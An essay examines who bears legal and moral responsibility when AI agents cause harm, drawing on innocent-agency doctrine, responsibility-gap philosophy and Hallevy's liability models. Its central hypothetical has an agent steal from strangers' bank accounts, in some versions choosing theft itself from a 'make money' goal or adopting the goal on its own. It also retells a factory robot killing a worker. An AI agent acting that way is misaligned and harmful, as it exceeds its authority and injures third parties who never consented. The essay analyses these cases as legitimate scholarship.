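# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm on human instructions

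## The chain from instruction to harm, and what a responsibility gap would be

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. It can send an email, fill in a form or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot leaves the person to act on its answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To be included, an agent had to be able to work towards a high-level objective, such as "make money", without step-by-step instructions.

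"Make money" is a goal-only instruction, which states the result the person wants and leaves the means to the agent. If the agent then harms somebody by a means nobody dictated, the person who gave the instruction can say they never asked for that, and the company that built the agent can say it never gave the instruction. The agent itself is a piece of software. Who is responsible is partly a question for criminal and civil law and partly one for moral philosophy, and both dealt with harm done through intermediaries long before AI agents existed.

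### One theft, three versions

A user's AI agent, which can operate a computer and move money, takes money from strangers' bank accounts. This case has three versions, which differ in what happened beforehand.

1. The user tells the agent to take money from other people's bank accounts, and it does.
2. The user says only "make money". The agent chooses to take it from bank accounts.
3. The user asks for nothing of the kind. The agent adopts the goal of getting money itself, and takes it from bank accounts.

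The account holders lose the same amount in all three versions, but the user contributes less to the theft in each. In version 1 the user supplied both the goal and the means, in version 2 only the goal, and in version 3 neither. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave experimental participants three similar stories, in which the victims' loss also stays the same across the stories.

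Words like "chooses" and "adopts" here describe which course of action the software selects, and leave open whether it has anything like a human intention. Staufer and colleagues likewise use "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation.

### Who is in the chain

The developer builds and trains the AI system, shaping what it can do and how it tends to behave. The developer usually knows more about both than anyone else, because it can run tests before release, but it does not know the particular user or instruction involved. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a developer knew. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the index.

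The deployer puts the system into service for users and decides which tools the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Sometimes developer and deployer are one company, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. In other cases the work is split, as when HubSpot, a business software company, offers agents that run on OpenAI's models and that its customers configure themselves. The platform and the customer each have part of the information needed to predict a theft, because the platform cannot foresee every setting in which the agent will be used and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

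The user is normally the person whose instruction starts the chain. Users know what they want but often know little about how the agent will get it. ChatGPT Agent answers ordinary questions and acts on websites through the same interface, so a user may not anticipate which request will lead to an action with real consequences. Most of the 30 indexed agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but with five of them the user cannot easily intervene between sending the request and the end of the task.

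The agent makes the plan and carries it out. In version 2, only the agent's plan includes the theft before it happens. Whether an agent "knows" that it is stealing is disputed, but the agent receives the information that would alert a person, and perhaps nobody else does.

An agent can also hand parts of a task to others. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), distinguishes delegation from a person to an agent, from one agent to another, and from an agent to a person. For agents further down the chain, often called sub-agents, it borrows an idea from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. In a long chain, every sub-agent may pass along a request that looks harmless by itself. A sub-agent told to transfer a sum between two accounts may have no information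 about whose money it is.

The last step in the chain can also be carried out by a person. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands such as making deliveries or taking photos (Built In, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). The agent in version 2 could use some of the stolen money to pay a courier to deliver the goods. The courier would know only an address and a fee. It is also unclear who would employ the courier. An AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract must be with someone else. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists the developer, the company that owns the account and the platform as candidates.

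The account holders are outside the chain. They gave no permission and had no chance to refuse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of how agent systems handle supervision, found that effects on third parties were often visible in the material it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice of an agent's act or had a way to challenge it. Existing controls mostly serve the user, who has no complaint in this example.

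### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks who is responsible for the theft may be asking about any of four things.

Causing a harm means playing a part in the events that lead to it. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, imagine a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but most people would not blame her for them. The user in version 2 caused the theft in this sense, because it would not have happened without the instruction.

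Being blameworthy means deserving blame because of one's own fault. The scientist is blameworthy if she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. The user in version 1 is also blameworthy, because he or she orders the theft.

Being answerable for a harm means owing others an explanation of one's part in it, whether or not one was at fault. The deployer arguably owes the account holders an explanation of how its product came to take their money, even if the deployer took every reasonable precaution.

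A person is liable if the law can punish them or make them pay. A court might order the deployer to repay the account holders under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

A deployer could therefore be answerable and liable for the theft without being blameworthy for it. Not every philosopher separates blame from answerability. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the field, that one critic would treat both as forms of answerability. The distinction is still useful in the bank example, because requiring the deployer to explain itself or pay does not settle whether anybody did wrong.

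Lauwaert and Oimann also describe role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as a teacher's duty to keep a classroom safe. These duties help determine who is to blame. If a developer's role includes testing an agent for dangerous behaviour before release, a developer that skips the tests is at fault, even if it knew nothing about the eventual user.

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that blame makes sense only where it can affect its target, in body or mind, and that present AI systems cannot be affected in either way. They allow that this could change, but add that a capacity for pain would not be enough, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. If they are right, the agent is a cause of the theft but not a candidate for blame, and we have to look for someone responsible among the people around it.

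### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame if, and only if, they meet two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition is that the person had enough control over what happened, and the knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what might happen. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, lists a causal connection to the outcome and the freedom to choose as separate requirements, but both fit under control.

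On one standard view, control is the power to have done otherwise. The ordinary user in version 2 had that power, since they could have typed a narrower instruction or none, whereas a user who types the instruction at gunpoint has no reasonable alternative. But the ordinary user may have lacked control once the agent was at work, and philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that it need not. They consider a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. They hold the driver responsible, even though he could do nothing at the moment of the crash, because he had decided to drive knowing of the risk. Others, including Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, hold that responsibility requires keeping control over what one has set in motion.

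The knowledge condition is easier to state than to apply. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems blameworthy only if he was aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might happen as a result and what else he could have done. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he apparently has an excuse.

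He loses the excuse if the ignorance is his own fault, for example because he never read the warning sign above the button or threw away the instructions on his first day at work. Most philosophers accept that such ignorance does not fully excuse. The condition therefore includes what a person should have known, and writers on the subject often require "reasonable foreseeability" rather than actual foresight.

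Philosophers disagree about how precisely someone must foresee a harm. Some require a belief about the kind of event that occurred, here that Mary might break her arm. Others require only that John believed somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal in version 2. Few people who type "make money" expect the agent to take it from strangers' bank accounts, but more of them might accept, if asked, that an agent with a free hand could do something unlawful. The stricter standard excuses nearly all of these users, but many of them may be responsible under the looser one.

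### What a gap would be

On a simple definition, a responsibility gap exists when a harm has occurred and nobody meets the two conditions. Kiener describes the worry this way in *AI and Responsibility*. Da Silva defines a gap more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility people think someone should bear, on a firm and considered intuition, and how much anyone actually bears according to the leading theories of moral responsibility.

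The broader definition suits cases like the bank theft better because it allows for partial gaps. Suppose the user in version 2 was a little careless and deserves a little blame. Then someone is responsible. But if emptying many accounts seems to call for far more blame than the user deserves for a moment's carelessness, and no one else can be blamed for the rest, the leftover blame is a partial gap.

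The definition also has a weakness in that it starts from intuitions. People who lose their homes in a storm may want someone to blame, but everyone in the debate agrees that a storm leaves no gap if all reasonable precautions were in place. Da Silva explains that their wish for a culprit is understandable but lacks the firm and plausibly justified intuition that a gap requires. Da Silva also quotes a different test, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists only if something that is at least a minimal agent did the act, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A storm fails this test because it is not an agent.

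Two other problems look like responsibility gaps to the victim. One is not knowing who did it. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping on chewing gum in the street. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone. Similarly, if the user in version 1 ordered the theft from an anonymous account and vanished, that user would be fully to blame, but nobody could tell the account holders who it was.

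The other problem is being unable to prove who is responsible. Investigators may be sure which user gave the order and still have no record that would satisfy a court. Agents make this more likely. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent passes a task to another, which then uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not that the first agent began the task, let alone which person instructed it. Better logs would solve this problem, but they cannot fill a responsibility gap in Da Silva's sense, because even a complete record would only confirm that nobody bears the missing responsibility.

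The term "responsibility gap" has no settled meaning, however. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the existing concept defective and would replace it with two others. "Epistemic responsibility gaps" are difficulties in identifying who is to blame, and "control misalignments" are cases where control is in the wrong place. The anonymous user in version 1 may well leave a gap in Veluwenkamp's terms, but not in Da Silva's. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, had gone further and called the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They see the real problem as a difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have. The agent in version 2 fits that description well, because it had the means to take the money and nothing in it worked as a conscience would have. But the account holders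 also want to know whether anyone wronged them, and the description does not settle that.

There is no reason to look for a gap in version 1, because the user wanted the theft, ordered it and knew what the order meant. In version 3 the user did none of this, so responsibility depends on what the developer and the deployer knew about the system and did about it. Version 2 is harder. An agent that plans its way from "make money" to a theft is plausibly a minimal agent, and a human employee who responded to the same two words by robbing strangers would certainly be to blame. Two parts of Himmelreich's test are therefore met. The remaining question is whether the user, the deployer or the developer, alone or together, bears as much responsibility as the theft seems to warrant. If not, version 2 contains a gap.

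## How criminal law treats harm done through an innocent person

Criminal courts have dealt with blameless intermediaries for centuries, mostly in poisoning cases. Someone who wants to kill a person gives poison to an intermediary, who believes it is medicine and passes it on to the victim. The doctrine of innocent agency allows a court to treat the planner as the killer, even though the intermediary gave the dose.

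The doctrine fills a gap in the ordinary law on helping with crimes. In the common law, which English judges developed case by case and many other countries inherited, the principal commits the offence and an accomplice, or accessory, helps or encourages it. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report from the body that proposes law reforms for England and Wales, gives the example of a robber and a lookout. Both are guilty of robbery and can receive the same punishment, although only the robber takes property by force and the lookout's guilt derives from the robber's.

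Accomplice liability does not work when the person who does the deed is innocent. A nurse who unknowingly gives poison commits no murder, so on a strict view there is no murder to which the poisoner could be an accomplice. Alldridge (1990) argues in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* that the doctrine grew out of this difficulty. Until the late eighteenth century, prosecutors could not charge an accessory until a court had convicted the principal, and the last remnant of that rule survived until 1826. Judges in the early cases therefore had to convict the planner as a principal or let the planner go. The High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004) repeats an eighteenth-century description of the doctrine as a "rule of necessity".

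### *R v Michael*

The best-known case is *R v Michael*, from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and put it away. The nurse's five-year-old son later found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder.

*11.3 Innocent agency*, part of the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the federal criminal code, explains that the law reaches this result by attributing the boy's act to the mother and combining it with her intention to kill.

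The mother had never asked the boy to do anything, and her plan had failed when the nurse put the bottle away. The baby died in a way she had not arranged and probably had not imagined. This was no defence, because she wanted the baby to die and the poison she supplied caused the death. *Saunders and Archer* (1575) went further. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder although he had meant to kill his wife, not the child.

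### The Australian provision, element by element

Section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code puts the doctrine into statute. A defendant who meets its two conditions is treated as having committed the offence and faces the same punishment as someone who committed it personally.

The first condition is that the defendant must have the required fault element for every physical element of the offence. The physical elements are conduct, circumstances or a result, and the fault element that goes with each is a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. Suppose A sends an unwitting man to fetch B's goods from a storeroom. The section can treat the man's conduct as A's, but A is guilty of theft only if A was dishonest and meant to deprive B of the goods. If A honestly believed that the goods were A's own, neither A nor the man commits theft.

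The second condition is that the defendant procures conduct by another person that would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it. To procure conduct is to cause it intentionally. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of drink-driving. A passenger who keeps buying drinks for a driver helps the driver commit the offence, while one who secretly spikes the driver's drink procures it, because the driver does not know that he is over the limit. A defendant can also procure conduct by threats, so A procures the theft if A frightens someone into fetching the goods. The guide concedes that Australian cases have not drawn a clear line between procuring an offence and merely encouraging it.

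The intermediary need not carry out every part of the offence. If A posts a fraudulent order to B and sends a dupe to collect the goods, A deceives B and the dupe obtains the goods. The court considers the two acts together and asks whether one person who had done both would have committed an offence.

Despite the doctrine's name, section 11.3 does not require the prosecution to prove that the intermediary was innocent. This helps the prosecution when nobody can establish what a courier knew about the contents of a bag. The judges in *Pinkstone*, however, describe the common law doctrine as depending on the intermediary's innocence. On their account, a courier who knows about the drugs is the perpetrator and the sender is an accessory.

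### Other codes

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, has a similar rule in section 2.06(2)(a). A person is accountable for another's conduct if, with the kind of culpability the offence requires, he causes "an innocent or irresponsible" person to engage in it. Unlike the Australian section, this one makes the intermediary's innocence part of the test. Alldridge reads it as also requiring the defendant to have the guilty state of mind when he sends the intermediary off.

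A broader provision in American federal law, section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another". The text does not mention the intermediary's state of mind.

Section 25 of the German Criminal Code defines a perpetrator only as someone who commits the offence personally or "through another", which lawyers call indirect perpetration. German courts and scholars have had to work out when a person acts through another, and the dominant view is that they do so when they control the act. A person who deceives or coerces the intermediary, or who exploits a child or someone with a severe mental illness, has that control because the intermediary lacks the knowledge, freedom or capacity to decide properly.

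German law also recognises a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", a person who commits a crime by controlling someone who is also guilty of it. In a case decided by the Federal Court of Justice in 1988, two people convinced a gullible police officer that a being called the Cat King would kill millions of people unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. The court held him guilty of attempted murder, since he could have realised that the killing was illegal. It also held the two people who had deceived him guilty as perpetrators.

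The idea matters more in organisations. In 1963 the criminal law scholar Claus Roxin argued that the head of a criminal apparatus can control a killing even when the subordinate who carries it out acts freely. If one subordinate refuses, another takes his place, so the killing happens whoever receives the order. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to members of East Germany's National Defence Council, whose decisions led to the killing of people trying to cross the border. The court treated them as indirect perpetrators even though the guards who fired were also guilty.

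The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also allows for this possibility. Under article 25(3)(a), a person can commit a crime through another "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Judges at the court relied on Roxin's theory in 2008 when they confirmed charges against the Congolese militia leaders Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert disagreed with the theory in Ngudjolo's case in 2012, arguing that control over an organisation dilutes the personal influence that committing a crime through another person requires.

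A common-law court would normally call such a leader an accomplice to the subordinate's crime. The leader would still be guilty, so the disagreement is largely about whether "accomplice" understates what the leader did.

### Why a free act breaks the chain

The law treats the boy's act as the mother's, but it does not treat a hired killer's act as the hirer's. The usual explanation is a rule about causation. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. They were describing a second person who exploits a situation the first created but does not act in concert with him.

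The philosophy dissertation *Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020) sets out an account from the American scholar Sanford Kadish. In one example, Alice distracts Violet and pays Peter to move Violet's wallet into Alice's bag. Alice's payment led to the theft, but Peter decided voluntarily to move the wallet. On Kadish's account, that intervening decision means we can't say Alice committed the theft herself, but she is guilty as Peter's accomplice.

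An innocent person's act does not break the causal chain, because it lacks one of the qualities that Hart and Honoré list. The nurse's son did not know what he was giving the baby, so his act was not informed. A person who acts under threat does not act freely. A chapter in an American treatise, also titled *Accomplice Liability*, compares such people to a trained dog. If a man teaches his dog to bring him the neighbour's newspaper every morning, the man is the thief. The same is true if he asks a friend to fetch the neighbour's lawnmower, falsely claiming to own it. In Capps's example, Peter is likewise the thief if he programs a drone to take the wallet.

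The rule protects people from answering for everything others go on to do. Williams, in *Finis for Novus Actus?*, describes the opposite extreme, where everyone has a duty to act in ways that do not lead others to cause harm. A shopkeeper would then have to worry about what each customer might do with a kitchen knife. Under the ordinary rule, only the customer is responsible for the customer's crime, unless the shopkeeper did enough to count as an accomplice.

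The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, applied the rule strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note on the case in the Journal of Criminal Law, the victim had asked Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and warned him not to go to sleep permanently. The victim injected himself, handed the syringe back and died. The judges held that someone who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it and dies. Kennedy had committed an offence by supplying heroin, but the injection was the victim's own act.

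The outcome of a more recent case depended on what counts as an "informed" decision. Benjamin Field made a bottle of whisky available to Peter Farquhar, who was 69. Farquhar died in October 2015, probably from the combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. The appeal judges upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know that the man drinking with him wanted him to die. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal (2026) held that this was a mistake and quashed the conviction. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, and Field's hidden intention did not change that, so in law Field's part was no different from Kennedy's.

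On the 2026 reasoning, an act is uninformed when the person is wrong about the act itself, as the nurse's son was about the bottle. Ignorance of somebody else's motive is not enough. Taking the sedative might have been an uninformed act, but nobody proved whether Farquhar took it knowingly or Field gave it to him in secret, and the judge had not properly directed the jury on the point. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, but it also allowed the prosecution to appeal to the Supreme Court because the new decision conflicted with the one from 2021.

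Capps, a critic of the rule, doubts that a voluntary act in the middle of the chain should matter as much as Kadish's account implies. He recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's charge that President Truman committed massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many people disputed the word "massacres", but Capps knows of nobody who seriously replied that the pilots committed them and Truman did not. In ordinary speech, we seem willing to say that someone did a thing through the free acts of others.

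Another person's deliberate act does not always break the chain of causation. Alldridge imagines a man who lies in court so that the state will execute someone, and another who exposes his victim to lethal fire from the police. He would hold both men liable for the deaths as perpetrators. The executioner and the police officers know what they are doing but act lawfully, so there is no guilty killer to whom the men could be accomplices.

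### Where the doctrine stops

Some offences apply only to particular people, which can make it difficult to convict someone outside that group who acts through an innocent person. The English Court of Appeal faced this difficulty in *R v Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife and falsely led him to believe that she consented. Under English law at the time, a husband living with his wife could not be guilty of raping her. The court nevertheless upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting rape, and added that he could have been tried as the principal, with Cogan as his innocent agent.

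The remark about innocent agency is hard to defend, even though few people would want Leak to go free. Alldridge points out that to charge Leak as the principal, prosecutors would have had to allege that he had intercourse with his wife without her consent. He had not, and even if he had, it would not have been a crime at the time. England has since abolished the husband's immunity, but the same problem arises wherever an offence depends on who the offender is.

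Section 11.3 in effect rejects *Cogan and Leak*, because it requires that the conduct would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it. The Attorney-General's Department gives an example with more practical importance today. Someone threatens a federal official, who then abuses his office to benefit the person making the threats. That person is dishonest and has procured the conduct, but cannot commit an offence that only officials can commit. By contrast, section 2.06(5) of the Model Penal Code allows a conviction in these cases unless it would defeat the purpose of the restriction, and the Law Commission's 2007 proposals would also have removed the barrier.

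Perjury raises a related problem because it consists of lying under oath, and someone who tricks a witness into giving false evidence has not taken an oath himself. The American treatise uses Kadish's word "nonproxyable" for offences whose definitions seem to require the offender to commit them in person.

The doctrine also does not apply when the intermediary acts for his own purposes. In October 1999 Anthony Pinkstone sent a box containing 725 grams of methylamphetamine from Sydney to Perth by air cargo. Police officers in airline uniforms handed it to the man who came to collect it. The High Court of Australia attributed the airline's carriage of the box to Pinkstone, because the airline knew nothing about the drugs and was doing what he had paid it to do. Two of the judges held that the police delivery was not Pinkstone's act, even though the box reached the person he intended, and two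 others agreed that this would be true if the police had taken over the box from the airline. Pinkstone still lost, because the statute defined supplying a drug to include sending it, and the airline had already flown the box to Perth.

In that judgment, the court also preferred the word "instrument" to "agent". In private law, an agent has authority to make contracts for someone else, and neither the airline nor the nurse's son had such authority in relation to the crime.

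A person who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime may still be guilty if he changes his mind before it is completed. In *White v Ridley* (1978), a man arranged for an airline to carry drugs into Australia, then tried to stop the shipment, but the airline carried it anyway. A majority of the High Court upheld his conviction for importing the drugs. Justice Gibbs reasoned that a person who withdraws must do so in time and take whatever steps he reasonably can to undo what he has set in motion. This is harder when the carrier is unwitting, because a guilty partner may give up when the planner pulls out, but an airline that doesn't know about the drugs has no reason to treat the cancellation as urgent.

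### Does the doctrine stretch the offence?

Alldridge thinks the law would be better off without a special rule on innocent agency. His main objection rests on the principle of legality, under which the state may punish people only for conduct the law clearly forbids. A court violates this principle when it convicts someone of one thing because he did something else equally bad.

His argument depends on a distinction between result-crimes and conduct-crimes. Murder is a result-crime, because the law forbids causing a death by any means. A conviction in *R v Michael* therefore needs no legal fiction, since the mother handed over poison with intent to kill, and it caused a death. A conduct-crime, such as theft, burglary or rape, consists of a particular forbidden act, and when someone commits one through an intermediary, the intermediary performs that act.

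Alldridge's example is Fagin, who sends children out to steal handkerchiefs in Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist*. In England a child under ten cannot commit a crime. The innocent-agency view holds that Fagin himself steals a handkerchief when Oliver takes it. But Fagin may be asleep then, and the law usually requires the guilty state of mind and the act to coincide. A court could look instead at what Fagin had in mind when he sent the boys out, but it would then have to ask which thefts he contemplated, as courts already do with accomplices. Burglary fits the innocent-agency view even less well, because the burglar must enter a building. In 1911 an English court held that a man who sent his dog onto someone's land had not entered the land himself. Alldridge doubts that sending in a child, a monkey or a robot would count as entry either.

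He would instead keep treating such people as accomplices but drop the requirement that someone else could be convicted. Cogan's mistake excused him, but Leak's wife had still been raped, and Leak could be an accomplice to that wrongful act.

Kadish, whom Alldridge quotes, sees the problem as technical. If the law can convict someone for helping a guilty thief, he sees no moral or policy reason to spare someone who causes an unwitting person to take the property. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, replied to Alldridge that the doctrine of innocent agency makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory to a crime that nobody committed. Williams argued that courts should use the doctrine only where they can properly regard the intermediary's act as the instigator's, and that ordinary causation can deal with other cases, so there is no need to choose between innocent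 agency and causation. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, answered that existing complicity law already covered the cases. He added that a draft criminal code for England and Wales, which included a wide version of the doctrine, went far beyond the natural sense of words.

The legality objection is weaker against a statute that openly makes it an offence to cause somebody else's conduct, as Alldridge accepted in 1990. Under such a statute, prosecutors only have to allege that Fagin caused the child to take the handkerchief, not that he took it himself. Alldridge still thought these provisions unnecessary, but no longer said that they required untruthful charges. Section 11.3 can be defended in the same way. This defence doesn't settle Alldridge's question about Fagin's state of mind, however. A court must still decide how closely the theft has to match what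 Fagin had in mind when he sent the children out, which is harder the less specific his instructions were.

Even a broad doctrine may sometimes leave nobody guilty. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave his driver careless directions. The driver followed them and was not careless himself. The conductor was charged with aiding and abetting the driver's offence, but the driver had committed none, and the conductor had not been driving. Alldridge considers his acquittal correct and says that Parliament could create a new offence if careless non-drivers became a serious problem. The Law Commission admitted that it was unclear how its own draft code would treat such a case. No offence fitted what the conductor had done, but he was at fault and could be blamed, so there was no responsibility gap.

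## The view that the user acts through the AI agent

On one view, courts should treat what an AI agent does as the act of whoever set it going, usually the user. In *R v Michael*, a nurse's five-year-old son gave a baby poison that the baby's mother had supplied, and the court treated his act as the mother's. The boy was too young to be convicted of murder, and a court cannot convict an AI agent of a crime such as theft either.

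There are strong arguments for this view. The user chose to get something done through the agent and stood to profit from it. If the agent's lack of guilt protected the user, people could avoid punishment by having a machine commit their crimes, as poisoners might once have done by having a child deliver the poison. The law would also not need a new theory, because innocent agency already covers deceived nurses, young children and airlines, and an AI agent would be one more intermediary that cannot itself be guilty.

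### Hallevy's three models

The best-known version of this view comes from the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy. His paper *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposes three models of liability for crimes involving AI.

In the "perpetration-via-another" model, the AI system is an innocent agent, like a child or an animal. The guilty person is whoever used the system to commit the offence, which may be the programmer or the user. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, gives the example of a dog owner who orders his dog to attack somebody.

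The "natural-probable-consequence" model covers programmers and users who never meant the system to commit an offence. Hallevy's example, as Kingston retells it, is a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory that wrongly classed a worker as a threat to its task and pushed him into a machine, killing him. The name comes from an American rule about accomplices, under which someone who helps with one crime can also be guilty of a further crime that was its natural and probable consequence. Kingston points out that the accomplice must have known a criminal scheme was under way. Nobody in the factory had a criminal scheme, so the American rule would not cover Hallevy's example. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article for Australian barristers, compares the model to criminal negligence. Under that reading, no earlier crime is required, but the model only works for offences that a person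 can commit by carelessness.

In the "direct liability" model, the AI system is itself the offender if it meets both the physical and fault elements of an offence. This is easiest to imagine for strict liability offences such as speeding, where a self-driving car might be guilty just for exceeding the limit. Hallevy compares AI systems to companies, which courts already convict. He later accepted, in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, but maintained that such liability, though "odd", was inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law changed.

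Most scholars of international law reject machine liability, according to *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026). They doubt that a machine can have a guilty mind or that punishment would mean anything to it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a practical difficulty. If the state punishes one copy of an agent, the user can open a new chat and start again, and if it punishes the whole model, it also disables countless copies that did nothing wrong. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) accepts that there is a coherent case for machine liability but rejects the idea because it would require radical changes to the law and less disruptive measures could achieve much the same.

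Holding a machine directly liable would not excuse the user. Hallevy would hold the machine liable in addition to the programmer or user, so we would still have to decide what those people had done wrong.

### Tool or innocent agent

The wording of the statutes is a problem for the comparison with a child. Section 11.3 of the Australian code applies when the defendant procures conduct by "another person", and the Model Penal Code and the Rome Statute also require the intermediary to be a person. An AI agent is not a person in law. A judge could read "person" loosely, but the principle of legality, on which Alldridge relied, is a reason not to read a criminal statute that way.

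The comparison is also inexact. The nurse's son did not know what was in the bottle, whereas an agent that empties bank accounts may have processed all the information about whose money it is. Like a nine-year-old who knows he is stealing, such an agent lacks legal capacity rather than information.

Coco therefore prefers a simpler analysis, in which the user commits the crime directly and the AI system is the means. He writes, "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, agrees that a robot is a tool when someone uses it to carry out a criminal plan. She treats a tool with some intelligence the same as a purely mechanical one, like a gun.

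An AI agent's ability to make its own plans doesn't, by itself, relieve the user of responsibility for the harm, because that normally takes another person's free and informed decision. Some people will feel that an agent that plans is more than a tool, and Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, describes generative AI as blurring the line between a tool and an independent actor. But a dog trained to steal newspapers also finds its own way across the garden, and its trainer is still responsible for the theft.

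Coco thinks the choice makes little difference, because the user is a perpetrator on either analysis. It can matter in two situations, one of which concerns timing. If the agent is a tool, the user's criminal conduct is giving the instruction, and he needs the guilty state of mind only when he gives it. This avoids Alldridge's puzzle about Fagin, who may be asleep when the children steal.

The other situation involves offences that seem to require the offender's own body. Hörnle asks whether a man commits a sexual offence that requires bodily contact if he makes a robot touch the victim. She would convict him, but thinks courts must decide the question separately for each offence. Similarly, Alldridge doubts whether a burglar can "enter" a building by sending in a robot.

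Neither analysis helps prove what the user had in mind, which is the main difference between the three versions of the bank theft.

### The three versions of the bank theft

In English law, theft means dishonestly appropriating someone else's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. The appropriation is the physical element, and dishonesty and the intention to deprive are the fault element.

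In version 1 the user told the agent to take money from other people's accounts. The agent's transfers are the physical element of the offence, whether we treat them as the user's own act, done with a tool, or attribute them to the user through innocent agency. The instruction shows the user's intention. It doesn't matter that the agent chose which accounts to empty, just as it didn't matter in *Saunders and Archer* that the poison killed the wrong person.

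Krook reaches the same verdict but suggests that a user who merely orders the crime would be guilty as an accessory or a conspirator. It is more accurate to call the user the thief, because an accessory needs someone else to commit the offence, a conspiracy needs at least two people to agree, and in version 1 the user is the only person involved.

Proving what happened may be harder than deciding how the law applies. Kingston describes British cases in which defendants blamed malicious software for crimes committed from their computers. A teenager accused of attacking a computer system said that a hidden program had launched the attack and then erased itself, and his lawyer persuaded the jury that this might be true. A user in version 1 could similarly claim that the agent stole on its own initiative, as in version 3. If the record of the user's instructions survives, it would usually be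 enough to settle the question.

The agent in version 1 may also go further than the user asked, for example by blackmailing a bank clerk to get a password. Krook would hold the user responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as a possible outcome. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen*, a 1985 decision about criminals acting together. In *R v Jogee* (2016), however, the UK Supreme Court held that this line of cases was mistaken. Foresight is no longer enough by itself, though a jury may infer from it that the defendant intended the further crime. A user who never thought of blackmail is therefore guilty only of the theft.

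A court cannot use innocent agency to convict the user in version 2. The doctrine could attribute the agent's transfers to the user, but not an intention the user never had. Someone who typed "make money" and expected the agent to sell things online was not dishonest and did not intend to deprive anyone of anything. Section 11.3 requires the defendant to have the fault element personally, and so does the ordinary law of theft if the agent is a tool.

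*R v Michael* does not help the prosecution. Events also departed from the mother's plan, but she wanted the death itself. The user in version 2 has a lawful aim, to get money, and only the means are criminal.

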